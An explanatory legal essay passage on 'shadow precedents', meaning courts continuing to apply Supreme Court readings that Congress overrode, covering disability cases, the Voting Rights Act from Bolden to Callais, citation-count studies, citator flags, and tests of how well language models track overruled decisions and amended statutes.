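Many of these employees might have lost anyway. Widiss acknowledges that some had conditions too mild to qualify even under the broader definition, and that some employers could probably have proved a lawful reason for their actions. She still thinks it highly likely that courts wrongly dismissed at least some claims.

Lawyers probably deserve much of the blame. Widiss did not review the briefs, but she cites Kevin Barry, Brian East and Marcy Karin's survey of early complaints. Of the complaints that included a claim unrelated to accommodation, 62.5% did not allege that the employer regarded the worker as disabled, although this was usually the easiest route under the new Act. In *Marsh v. Terra International* (2015), an Oklahoma judge called it "disappointing" that experienced discrimination lawyers had overlooked an amendment that favored their client.

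Judges must apply the current statute even when neither side cites it, and this one came up often. People filed about 5,000 ADA cases in federal trial courts in 2013, so a judge who missed the amendments had probably decided other cases under them. Widiss nevertheless suggests that the errors often came from poor information rather than defiance of Congress. Some judges quoted the new test beside the old one, which suggests confusion more than defiance, since a judge trying to evade the Act would have had little reason to show the conflict.

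### Later evidence

Unlike Widiss, Porter counted the mistakes. She searched for federal decisions from 2014 to 2018 that discussed the definition of disability and found 976. She judged that 210 of them, about a fifth, wrongly held that the plaintiff was not disabled. Her earlier survey of decisions through 2013 found only seven such rulings, plus eight cases that she thought the lawyers had argued badly.

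Not all of the 210 are plain errors in Widiss's sense. Porter includes *Mastrio*, the kidney stone case that Widiss considered debatable, and cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer failed to make the right argument. A narrower count would start with the 54 decisions that cited none of the new statutory law and the 34 that used the old "regarded as" test. The two groups overlap, so together they make up between 6% and 9% of the total. The plaintiff had no lawyer in 25 of the 54.

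Some of these mistakes are hard to explain as close calls. In *Romeo v. Dart* (2016), a man with multiple sclerosis could no longer walk more than fifty yards without a cane, and his condition worsened until he could not move his arms and legs. Because he had asked to work closer to home, the judge considered only whether driving was a major life activity, and relied on old cases holding that it was not. Porter suspects hostility to the ADA may explain some of the rulings, but admits she cannot distinguish it from honest error.

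Appeals courts did not correct the problem consistently. In *Alexander v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2016), the D.C. Circuit reversed a trial judge who had relied on old precedents to reject a claim based on alcoholism, because the judge had not considered whether the employer regarded the plaintiff as disabled. The same year, in *Ferrari v. Ford Motor Company*, the Sixth Circuit applied the *Sutton* test seven years after the Act took effect, requiring an employee to show that Ford thought him unable to do a broad class of jobs. Anderson (2022), in *No Disability If You Recover*, found that courts were still applying that test to people with short-term conditions and citing decisions from before the Act to exclude them.

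## Voting rights: the intent test after Congress replaced it in 1982

In 1982, Congress overrode a U.S. Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act by replacing the words the Court had interpreted. The Court applied the new text to election districts for about forty years. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it adopted a reading that three dissenting justices considered a return to the one Congress had overridden. The majority relied partly on the Constitution, which Congress cannot change by statute.

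### *Mobile v. Bolden*

From 1911, three commissioners governed Mobile, Alabama. Elections were *at large*, meaning that every voter in the city could vote on all three seats. About 35% of the residents were Black, but no Black candidate had ever won. Black and white residents mostly voted for different candidates, so the white majority could fill every seat. Southern Changes' *The Bolden Decision Stonewalls Black Aspirations* explains that Black candidates would have lost even if every eligible Black resident had registered and voted for them.

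Black residents sued in 1975, arguing that the system diluted their votes. They relied on the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments and on section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which then barred states from imposing any voting rule "to deny or abridge" the right to vote on account of race. They won at trial and on appeal, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980). Justice Potter Stewart wrote the main opinion for a *plurality* of four justices, one short of a majority.

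Stewart dealt with the statute in about a page. He wrote that the language of section 2 "no more than elaborates upon" the Fifteenth Amendment, which uses nearly the same words. At the 1965 hearings, a senator had called section 2 almost a rephrasing of the amendment, and the attorney general had agreed. Stewart therefore concluded that it added nothing to the constitutional claim.

He then concluded that both constitutional amendments prohibit only purposeful discrimination. Black residents could "register and vote without hindrance", and they had not proved that anyone had adopted or kept at-large elections to weaken their votes.

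Congress could override Stewart's reading of section 2 by rewriting the section, but it had no such power over his reading of the amendments. Its law protecting pregnant workers had likewise left *Geduldig*'s constitutional holding in place. Justice Marshall's dissent in *Bolden* shows that the two questions are separate. He agreed with Stewart that section 2 set the same standard as the Fifteenth Amendment, but he thought both prohibited discriminatory effects.

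### The results test

In her *Callais* dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that private plaintiffs filed only 10 vote-dilution suits in the year after *Bolden*, down from 60 the year before. The House responded by replacing "to deny or abridge" with "in a manner which results in a denial or abridgement". A Senate subcommittee led by Orrin Hatch wanted to keep section 2 as *Bolden* had interpreted it. It objected that the House's wording would require proportional representation, with each racial group winning seats in line with its share of the population.

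Senator Bob Dole worked out a compromise that kept the House's wording and added a definition of a violation. A state violates section 2 if, "based on the totality of circumstances", its political process is not equally open to a racial group because the group's members have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to participate and to elect representatives of their choice. The compromise also included a proviso that the section creates no right to proportional representation.

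Dole took most of the definition from *White v. Regester* (1973), in which the Supreme Court had found that two Texas counties' districts unconstitutionally diluted minority votes. The Senate committee wrote that it rejected *Bolden*'s intent test because officials could too easily invent a nonracial explanation. Anticipating a constitutional objection, the committee accepted that the Fifteenth Amendment itself bars only intentional discrimination, but the amendment also lets Congress enforce it "by appropriate legislation". In *City of Rome v. United States*, decided the same day as *Bolden*, the Court had allowed Congress to ban certain voting changes because of their effects.

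The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the new text in 1986 in *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a case about legislative districts in North Carolina. Under *Gingles*, minority voters must show that they are numerous enough and live close enough together to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district. They must also show that they tend to vote alike, and that the white majority usually votes as a bloc and defeats their candidates. If they succeed, the judge considers the wider circumstances, such as the state's history of discrimination and how often minority candidates win.

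In *Thornburg v. Gingles*, Justice Brennan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had allowed plaintiffs to prove a violation "by showing discriminatory effect alone". Justice O'Connor agreed only with the result, but she too wrote that Congress had meant to reject the intent test. Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Powell and Rehnquist joined her opinion. All three had signed Stewart's opinion in *Bolden*, so most of the justices behind that opinion accepted that Congress had replaced their reading.

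### One map under both tests

Kagan's dissent in *Callais* opens with an imaginary state. Adding round numbers makes it easier to compare the tests. The state has six districts of 60,000 voters each. One is a circular county in the middle, with 54,000 Black voters and 6,000 white voters. Each of the five districts around it has 54,000 white voters and 6,000 Black voters. Suppose everyone votes, with 90% of Black voters choosing Democrats and 90% of white voters choosing Republicans. The Democrat wins the circular district with 49,200 votes, and Republicans win the other five.

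The legislature then cuts the circle into six equal slices and joins each slice to a sixth of the surrounding area. Every new district has 14,000 Black voters and 46,000 white voters. The Democratic candidate in each district receives 17,200 votes and loses.

Under *Gingles*, the Black voters have a strong case. The old county shows that they can form a majority in a compact district, and the election returns show that each group votes as a bloc. If the state also has a long history of discrimination that still affects its politics, they will probably win without having to prove why the legislature cut up the county.

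Under *Bolden*'s intent test, the voters must prove that legislators acted at least partly to weaken Black votes. Evidence that the legislators foresaw this effect is not enough. If the records show only that the legislators wanted six Republican seats, the voters will probably lose.

The results test does not guarantee Black voters seats. They make up 23% of this electorate, so proportional representation would give them one or two seats. But if they were spread evenly across the state, they could not form a majority in any reasonable district, and a *Gingles* claim would fail even if their candidates never won.

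### *Brnovich* and *Milligan*

In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court made section 2 harder to use against rules about casting ballots. The majority upheld two Arizona rules without requiring proof of intent, but it told judges to consider, among other things, whether a rule departs from what was standard practice in 1982. Kagan wrote in 2026 that no section 2 suit against such a restriction had succeeded since *Brnovich*.

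The effects test seemed safer in districting cases. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama argued that voters challenging its congressional map should lose if it had about as many majority-Black districts as the typical map in a large set drawn by computer without racial data. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that section 2 "turns on the presence of discriminatory effects, not discriminatory intent". He also rejected the argument that Congress lacked the power to ban such effects.

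Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the fifth vote, but he left open whether states could go on drawing districts by race indefinitely. Three years later, he and Roberts joined the majority in *Callais*.

### *Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. In 2022 the state adopted a map with one majority-Black congressional district out of six, and a federal judge applying *Gingles* found that it probably violated section 2. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district that stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, a shape it chose to protect Republican incumbents, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Other voters sued, arguing that the state had unconstitutionally sorted people by race.

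The U.S. Supreme Court heard a second argument in October 2025 and struck down the new map on April 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Alito wrote that complying with section 2 can justify using race to draw districts, but that section 2, properly interpreted, had never required Louisiana to draw the second district.

Alito began with the phrase "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, and therefore on how the state draws its lines. The state may draw them to protect incumbents or to help a party, since the Court held in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts cannot hear challenges to partisan gerrymandering. Alito reasoned that section 2 entitles a minority voter to whatever chance results from the state's permissible criteria, "nothing less and nothing more".

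He added that the Constitution supported this reading because the Fifteenth Amendment bars only purposeful discrimination, for which he cited *Bolden*, and because Congress cannot enforce a right by changing what the right is. Section 2 therefore applies only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

The majority said it was updating *Gingles* rather than abandoning it. Plaintiffs must now offer an alternative map that is drawn without using race and achieves all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. They must also show racial bloc voting that party loyalty does not explain. When judges weigh the wider circumstances, they must focus on present-day intentional discrimination. Alito justified the changes by citing social progress and the growth of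 two-party competition in the South, *Rucho*, and computers that make alternative maps easy to produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the result as a significant narrowing of vote-dilution claims.

In the imaginary state, the change decides the case. If the legislature announces that it wanted six Republican seats, the Black voters must find a map with six Republican seats and a majority-Black district. Under the voting pattern assumed above, a district that is half Black and half white is tied, and any larger Black share gives the Democrat a majority, so no such map can exist.

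| Test | What the Black voters must show | Likely result if the state wanted six Republican seats |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (*Bolden* plurality) | Legislators acted at least partly to weaken Black votes | They lose without evidence of a racial purpose |
| Results (*Gingles*) | A compact majority, bloc voting and unequal opportunity in all the circumstances | They win |
| *Callais* | An alternative map that meets the state's goals, bloc voting that party does not explain, and evidence pointing to present-day intentional discrimination | They lose, because no such map exists |

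The *Callais* test differs from *Bolden*'s in that a court may sometimes find a violation without determining what motivated the legislature. Alito wrote that it may do so if, for example, the state has no partisan goal, a computer applying the state's own criteria produces many maps with a majority-Black district, and the state cannot give a legitimate reason for rejecting all of them. Kagan doubted that this would help many plaintiffs, because a state could usually name some other goal, such as protecting an incumbent or preserving the core of an existing district.

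States and courts acted on the ruling quickly. PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026) reported a month later that Louisiana had approved a map designed to give Republicans another seat. Black voters in Mississippi had won a case over state supreme court districts and expected special elections under a fairer map. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reported that *Callais* undid that victory, though the plaintiffs vowed to continue. After the November midterms, Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reported an election-law scholar's view that the results may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact, but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

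### Whether *Bolden* is a shadow precedent

The majority had a substantial reply to the charge that it had revived *Bolden*. Alito acknowledged that Congress had meant to repudiate that decision, and he did not rely on Stewart's interpretation of the old section 2. He cited *Bolden* as authority on the Fifteenth Amendment, where Congress had not overridden it and could not. He denied that plaintiffs must prove intent, saying they must show "exactly what the 1982 amendment" required. He also argued that striking down a map merely for having too few majority-minority districts would conflict with the proviso on proportional representation. On this account, the justices were interpreting the amended text within the limits of Congress's power.

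Kagan wrote that the decision "returns Section 2 to what it was under *Bolden*". Congress had adopted the results test because states could so easily offer nonracial explanations, and the majority had made those explanations a defense. She argued that *City of Rome* and *Milligan* had already settled that Congress may ban discriminatory effects in voting. Opponents of the 1982 amendment had already raised the link between race and party at the Senate hearings. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* likewise argues that the Court reduced section 2 to a "mere restatement" of the constitutional ban on purposeful vote dilution. Stewart had described the original section 2 in similar terms.

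The majority came closest to *Bolden*'s reasoning when it discussed *White*, the decision from which Congress had borrowed its new language. Stewart had explained *White* in 1980 as a case about purposeful discrimination. Alito conceded that the *White* Court had not said whether purpose must be proved, but he thought the evidence in that case pointed strongly to a discriminatory purpose, and he concluded that section 2 calls for a similar inference. Kagan replied that the *White* Court had also considered conditions that reveal no bad motive, such as language barriers. Her account fits the override better, because Congress used *White*'s words to get rid of the intent test and is unlikely to have adopted them as Stewart understood them.

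*Bolden* is still not quite the kind of shadow precedent that *Gilbert* was in the breastfeeding cases, where judges treated an overridden reading of a statute as if it still governed. The *Callais* majority reached something close to the overridden reading by combining a constitutional rule that Congress could not override with a narrower view of Congress's power to enforce it. The statute's text alone gives the majority much less support, since Congress had deliberately changed the wording to "results in". Much therefore depends on whether Congress may ban discriminatory effects to prevent intentional discrimination that is hard to prove, as the Court had said it may in *City of Rome* and *Milligan*.

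This route also makes the decision harder to override. After *Ledbetter*, Congress could pass another statute about pay. If it now restated the results test in plainer words, the Court could apply the same constitutional limit to the new text. Congress might do better to ban partisan gerrymandering in U.S. House elections, which *Rucho* left it free to do. A state could then no longer easily defend a congressional map by saying it wanted more seats for one party, but the ban would not cover state legislatures or city commissions like Mobile's.

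## What citation counts and database flags show

Individual opinions prove that some judges follow overridden reasoning, but they cannot show how common this is, because anyone who searches for examples will find some. The main examples so far also all come from civil rights law. In *After the Override* (2017), Brian Broughman and Widiss tried to measure the practice across federal statutes. They counted how often courts cited Supreme Court decisions before and after Congress overrode them, and compared the change with what happens after the Court overrules a decision.

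### How the study worked

Broughman and Widiss compared 166 decisions that Congress had overridden, 55 that the Supreme Court had overruled, and 141 controls that neither body had rejected but that resembled the others in subject, year and other respects. They needed the controls because courts tend to cite any decision less as it ages, so a drop in citations after an override might reflect only age.

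The overrides and overrulings took place between 1985 and 2011. The study tracked citations to each decision for 16 years, from five years before the event to ten years after it. The records are shorter for the most recent events because ten years had not yet passed.

The counts came from Shepard's, the Lexis service whose editors label each later citation of a decision by how the citing court treated it. Broughman and Widiss added up the positive and neutral citations and subtracted the negative ones, such as a remark that a statute has superseded the decision. They called the result *net citations*, which fall when judges stop citing a decision and also when they cite it only to say that it no longer holds.

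The shadow-precedent score is a decision's average net citations per year after the event, divided by its average per year before. A score of 1 means the average did not change. The calculation leaves out the year of the event and the next two years, when courts are still deciding many disputes that arose under the old law.

Three invented decisions show how the score works. Before the event, each has 42 positive or neutral citations a year and 2 negative ones, for a net count of 40.

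| Invented decision | Positive or neutral, after | Negative, after | Net, after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 2 | 38 | .95 |
| Overridden | 39 | 3 | 36 | .90 |
| Overruled | 30 | 10 | 20 | .50 |

Courts still cite the overruled decision 40 times a year, down slightly from 44. Its score drops by half mainly because a quarter of those citations now come with a warning not to rely on it.

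The actual mean scores were .97 for the controls, .89 for overridden decisions and .58 for overruled ones. Compared with the controls, an override lowered the score by .08 and an overruling by .39, so an override had about a fifth of the effect of an overruling.

A few decisions whose citations rose sharply could distort these means, but *Communication Breakdown* reports the same pattern in the medians, which such cases barely affect. Net citations to overruled decisions drop quickly, while those to overridden decisions decline slowly, at nearly the same rate as the controls. Courts still widely cite most overridden decisions as controlling ten years later.

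### Whether the small drop is a sign of disobedience

A score can be close to 1 even when every judge follows the override. Suppose courts cite a decision 40 times a year, but only four of those citations concern the point that Congress later overrides. If judges drop those four, the score is .90. Many overridden decisions may be like *Price Waterhouse*, which courts rightly still cite on stereotypes.

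Broughman and Widiss tested this possibility by rating each event on two measures. The first was depth, meaning how completely the new statute or decision rejected the old opinion. Greater depth went with a larger fall in citations in both groups, but the gap between the groups remained. Among decisions rated 3 for depth, the mean score was .91 after an override and .43 after an overruling. The second measure was how openly Congress or the Court expressed its disapproval. Overrulings still had considerably more effect than overrides when the researchers controlled for both ratings.

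The depth ratings rule out the simplest objection, that the study compared sweeping overrulings with minor overrides. But statutes and judicial opinions are hard to rate on one scale. An override reaches only the situations its text covers, so an override and an overruling with the same rating can leave lower courts with different amounts of the old reasoning to apply.

The second test covered individual points of law. Editors place numbered summaries called *headnotes* at the top of a published opinion, one for each point, and Shepard's records which headnotes a later citation relates to. For a random sample of cases in both groups, Broughman and Widiss marked by hand which headnotes the override or overruling had superseded. Net citations to those headnotes fell notably in both groups, but much more after an overruling.

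This is the study's best answer to the *Price Waterhouse* problem because it excludes citations to points that Congress left alone. It also qualifies the main result, since judges respond to overrides on the points that Congress addressed. It still cannot show whether a particular citation was a mistake. A judge who applied the overridden mixed-motive standard to an age claim in 1998 was citing a superseded headnote, but whether she was wrong depended on how she should have read Congress's silence about the age law.

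### What the counts leave out

Because nobody read the citations in context, the study cannot show that any particular citation was an error, as Widiss acknowledges in *Communication Breakdown*. She argues from the totals. If overrides worked as Congress intends, citations to the overridden case should drop sizably, as they do after overrulings, but on average they do not.

Part of the gap could come from courts properly citing the old precedent in cases about events before the override, because an overruling usually applies to pending cases and an override usually does not. Leaving out the first two years after an overruling or override removes many of these citations but not all. In *Rivers*, for example, the Supreme Court correctly applied the old reading in 1994, the first year the study would have counted after the 1991 override. Broughman and Widiss tried excluding longer and shorter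 periods and got the same general result. Few disputes from before an override should still be in court ten years later, so timing is a poor explanation for citations that late.

The overruled group also includes constitutional decisions, while Congress can override only interpretations of statutes. Constitutional overrulings may attract more publicity, or courts may cite constitutional decisions differently, so some of the gap between .58 and .89 may come from the kind of law involved. This problem affects the comparison with the controls less, and that comparison shows on its own that courts cite overridden decisions almost as if they had not been overridden.

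However, the controls cannot fully show what would have happened without the override, because Congress does not choose decisions at random. It may step in because lower courts are extending a decision to new situations, as they were doing with *Lorance* before 1991. Citations to such a decision might have risen without the override, and a score of .89 would then understate the override's effect. The Supreme Court may also prefer to overrule decisions that lower courts have already begun to abandon, in which case the decline in citations after an overruling would overstate its effect.

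Most of the citations in the study are neutral, and the net count weights them the same as positive ones, so a judge who mentions a decision as background adds as much to its count as a judge who relies on it to decide a case. After Congress rejected *Sutton* by name, positive citations to it fell considerably faster than total citations. Reliance on other overridden decisions may also fall faster than their net counts.

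The labels are sometimes wrong. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes two earlier comparisons of the main commercial *citators*, the services that track how later courts treat a decision. Both found that the services missed or mislabeled a substantial share of negative treatments. If Shepard's makes such mistakes equally often in all three groups, they make the comparison less precise but don't bias it. If its editors are more likely to miss a judge's remark that a statute has displaced a decision, the study exaggerates the difference between overrides and overrulings.

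The evidence therefore shows the average difference between overrides and overrulings much better than it shows the number of wrong decisions. That difference persists after adjustments for depth, timing and the particular point of law, so no single objection seems large enough to explain it away. The study gives no error rate, so a score of .89 does not mean that judges follow the old rule in 89% of the cases where Congress has replaced it.

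### Restorative and updating overrides

Averaging all 166 overrides also hides a large difference between two kinds. The study took its cases from a 2014 survey of overrides by Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge, who separated restorative overrides, such as the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, from updating or clarifying ones. In the second kind, Congress changes or clarifies the policy without blaming the Court, often because the justices have invited it to act.

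The mean score was .97 for the controls, .94 after updating overrides and .70 after restorative ones. A restorative override therefore lowered the score by .27, about two thirds of the effect of an overruling, while an updating override lowered it by only .03. The finding that overrides barely change citations thus applies mostly to updating overrides.

Part of that difference may be legitimate, because the old reasoning may still be sound where Congress only wanted a new policy. Many updating overrides are also small parts of large revisions of tax or bankruptcy law, and the old decision may have settled other questions that the revision did not touch. Even so, .94 is a surprisingly high score for decisions whose results Congress has replaced. *Communication Breakdown* points out the irony that judges who invite Congress to update a statute may go on using the old decision after Congress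 does so.

### How Westlaw and Lexis mark a decision

Lawyers usually check whether a precedent still holds by looking it up on Westlaw or Lexis, and seldom by reading every later statute. These services' citators, KeyCite and Shepard's, display a colored symbol beside a decision whose authority is in doubt. A red flag on Westlaw is the most serious warning. A lawyer who sees no symbol may reasonably assume that the decision is still good law.

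The editors who assign the symbols rely almost entirely on judges' opinions. They generally add a red flag or a warning as soon as the Supreme Court overrules a decision. They are not expected to work out how a new statute affects a decision, and after Congress overrides one, they generally wait until a judge writes in an opinion that the statute has superseded it.

For a red flag, Westlaw also requires the judge to sit on a court at the same level as the one that made the decision, or higher. Only the Supreme Court can therefore trigger a red flag on its own decisions in this way, even if every appeals court in the country has recognized the override. Westlaw's rules make an exception when a statute rejects a decision by name, but Widiss found that the company did not always apply it.

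Overridden Supreme Court decisions took more than four years on average to get any flag, and only about 20% had a red flag on Westlaw. Widiss checked again in 2019 and found that the editors' rules were substantially unchanged and that still only about 20% of the decisions had red flags. She thought the first flag might be appearing sooner as electronic research improved. She suspects that the delays are longer for overridden lower court decisions, which she did not study.

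The delay before a decision is flagged also depends on the kind of override. Many decisions are flagged within a few months of a restorative override, but after an updating override the flag often takes several years to appear and sometimes never does. Lawyers are more likely to hear about a separate bill denouncing the Supreme Court than about one paragraph in a tax code revision, and a judge who hasn't heard about a change can't mention it in an opinion, which is what would prompt the flag.

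A lawyer could avoid the problem by starting with the statute's current text, as *Communication Breakdown* recommends, and checking whether the precedents interpreting it are older than its latest amendment. Judges could help by stating that an amendment supersedes a decision wholly or in part, which should produce a flag even if the judge still relies on the old decision for the question before her. Widiss also suggests that Westlaw and Lexis change their rules and a body such as the Congressional Research Service compile lists of overrides.

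Faster flags would mainly help lawyers who did not know that an override existed. A symbol on the whole decision would not show which of its points survive or whether its reasoning still applies to a related statute. A red flag on *Price Waterhouse* might discourage some lawyers from citing its ruling on stereotypes, which is still valid.

### Missing information, unclear scope and ideology

The flagging delays support Widiss's view that judges usually follow overridden decisions because they lack information, not because they mean to defy Congress. Restorative overrides lead to quick flags and a large drop in citations, while updating overrides lead to slow flags and almost no drop. The plain errors she found in disability cases also fit this explanation.

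The flags' own effect on citations is harder to determine. They appear when a judge writes that Congress has superseded a decision, so a late flag may be a result of judges not knowing about the override as well as a cause. A well-publicized override can lead to both an early flag and a drop in citations, and citations might have dropped without the flag.

Uncertainty about an override's scope would produce much the same pattern. A judge has good reason to discard the old reasoning along with the result when Congress says that the Court misread a statute, but has to guess how much of that reasoning to keep when Congress changes a policy without comment. Restorative overrides should therefore reduce citations more even if every judge knows about every override. The judges in the breastfeeding cases knew about the 1978 Act and disagreed about its reach, so they would have learned nothing new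 from a flag on *Gilbert*.

A third explanation is that judges keep citing the precedents whose results they like. Broughman and Widiss found no evidence that ideology was the driving factor. Restorative overrides, in which Congress denounces the Supreme Court's decision, usually concern matters that divide the parties. Judges with strong views should therefore have resisted these overrides the most, but citations fell furthest after them.

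In *Overruled?* (2004), the political scientist Jeb Barnes examined 100 overrides and found that 49 were followed by significant disagreement among judges. None of the civil rights overrides led to a consensus.

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Barnes looked at whether judges agreed with one another after an override, while Broughman and Widiss looked at how often they cited the old decision. If every court overlooked an amendment, Barnes would find consensus, but the shadow-precedent score would stay near 1. If half the courts applied the old reasoning and the other half explained why Congress had rejected it, Barnes would find sharp disagreement, but the score could fall far.

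Judges without strong views can differ over a vague statute, so disagreement does not prove ideology either. But the 2017 result does not rule out ideology in a smaller group of contested cases. It averages many subjects, including technical ones in which few judges have a political stake, and mostly reflects routine citations by lower courts. *Ledbetter*, *Gross* and *Nassar* were all civil rights cases that the Supreme Court decided five to four. The justices knew about the overrides, so missing information cannot explain their votes.

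Missing information probably best explains the many routine citations that follow obscure overrides. Unclear scope of the override explains more of the disputes in which a judge discusses the override but still applies the old reasoning. Ideology is most plausible as an explanation in civil rights, which also supplied most of the well-known examples of shadow precedents, so those examples are a poor guide to why a bankruptcy judge cites an outdated case.

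### Language models and overruled decisions

Lawyers now also ask language models whether a decision is still good law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, cite a Thomson Reuters survey in which the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, with legal research among the most common uses. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though they looked up sources before answering. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material made up by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the documented cases concern judges' own orders.

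Invented cases are fairly easy to catch because a lawyer who looks them up won't find them. An overridden decision is real, and a language model can quote it accurately. To answer correctly, the model also has to identify the later statute and determine how it affected the decision.

Researchers have mostly tested models on the easier problem of overruling. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, includes one in which a model decides whether a passage from an opinion overrules an earlier case. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models to name the year the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 decisions. Both tests concern changes that courts announced in their own opinions.

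In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) made the task more realistic by giving models whole opinions. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority expressly overruled the earlier decision. The median opinion was about 17,600 words. The first task was to read the later opinion and name every case it overruled. The second was to say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, which was always true. The third reversed the two cases, so the answer was always false.

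| Model | Names all overruled cases | Confirms a true overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |

A model can reject the reversed claim by comparing the two dates, so the perfect scores in the last column mean less than they seem to. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low in the middle column largely because it answered "unknown" in 131 of the 236 cases. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. A lawyer would probably prefer the more cautious model, because she would read the opinion after an "unknown" but not after a confident denial.

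GPT-5 also did much better on recent cases, correctly naming the overruled cases for 82% of the pairs from 1954 onward but only 35% of those from before 1882, although the earliest group had just 17 pairs. AI companies have since replaced these 2025 models with much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The test's design is a more lasting limitation. Zhang and her colleagues excluded every decision that the Supreme Court had merely limited or discredited, and they did not test overrides at all, so a model could score 100% and still treat *Gilbert* as good law on breastfeeding.

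Demir and Canbaz included milder forms of disapproval. They gave models passages from 239 citing cases and asked how each court had treated the earlier decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, at 79% accuracy, and GPT-5-mini did best with the finer labels, at 68%. Gemini found 21 of the 30 examples in the most serious category, decisions that a court has overruled or reversed. No label is specific to decisions superseded by statute. Because the models, like the editors at Westlaw and Lexis, relied on signals from judges, a tool built this way would flag an override only after some court had recognized it.

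### Language models and amended statutes

A second group of tests measures whether models apply the right version of a statute. Prior and colleagues wrote 312 questions about German law with the help of a model, and legal experts checked them. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of his lease. Before January 1, 2025, the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since then an email has been enough. A model that has learned only the old text will wrongly treat his objection as invalid.

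On 115 questions about amendments made after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 reached the right result 40% of the time without outside sources, and it never received full marks for its reasoning. When a search system supplied only the provisions in force on the date in question, the model reached the right result 83% of the time. With ordinary web search, the figure was only 47%. The 40% is partly luck, because many of the questions had only two possible answers. The test was also somewhat unfair to the model without sources, because the instructions told it to rely on legal texts it had not received.

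The researchers also tested for the opposite mistake, with questions about events that took place before an amendment. GPT-5.2 answered 50% of the simpler questions correctly without help, 47% with web search, and 73% when given the correct historical provisions. Lawyers need both abilities, because a tool that always applied the newest text would have given the mechanics in *Rivers* the wrong answer.

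These questions are about replaced statutory text, and the models failed many of them because they had never seen the new version. Shadow precedents are a different problem because they can mislead even a judge who is reading the new text.

Until 2018, Indian courts had wide discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of that year made such orders the normal remedy, with exceptions, but many decisions based on the old approach remain. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) report a small test in which they gave three chatbots 60 questions on contract law, ten of them about the amended law. ChatGPT answered seven of the ten correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On the other 50 questions, they scored 92%, 80% and 72%.

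John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training data may outweigh the amendment, an effect they call "precedent overfitting". If they are right, something like a shadow precedent could arise in a model without any legal argument, because the old rule appears more often. Their data cannot establish this, and they acknowledge that they could not observe what caused the answers. In the next-hardest category, on damages and contract terms, the chatbots scored eight, seven and six out of ten, each only one question better than in the hardest category. One of the errors they describe was an invented seven-day notice period, which came from neither the old law nor the new.

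Their data on confidence are more troubling. The chatbots rated their certainty from 1 to 10, and Meta AI gave itself at least a 9 on all 19 questions it got wrong. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have encouraged high ratings. Even so, a lawyer could not have used Meta AI's ratings to decide which answers to check.

### When the record is silent

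A legal research tool can also give a model a list of which documents have replaced which. This should help when the list is complete, but the record of overrides on Westlaw and Lexis is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what a model does when such a list has gaps. It uses internet standards instead of law because their publisher keeps a reliable record of replacements.

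In each test, a model had to check an answer that cited one standard. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of that standard and a newer one, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. Sometimes it also saw a line from the record. The researchers had deleted the entries for 24 of the 48 replacements, so in those cases the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

| Model | Replacements caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
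|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every model did worse with the record than without it, and in most of the cases it missed, its answer contained no objection. The models also caught fewer cases when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. A missing flag on Westlaw is similar. It correctly indicates that the editors have recorded no warning, but a reader may take it to mean that the decision is safe.

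When the researchers warned the models that the record was incomplete, or described it as an unverified note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost. Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13. But the models again raised false alarms about some older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing, though only when the two documents had nearly identical titles. An override often changes only part of a decision's effect, so a model that treated every amendment as a complete replacement would also give bad legal advice.

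The experiment does not show how these models would handle statutes and precedents. A new standard usually replaces the whole of an old one, and its summary often repeats much of the old summary, which makes the replacement easier to recognize. But an override seldom resembles the opinion it supersedes. The result is still a good reason to tell a model, and the lawyer using it, that citators can take years to record an override.

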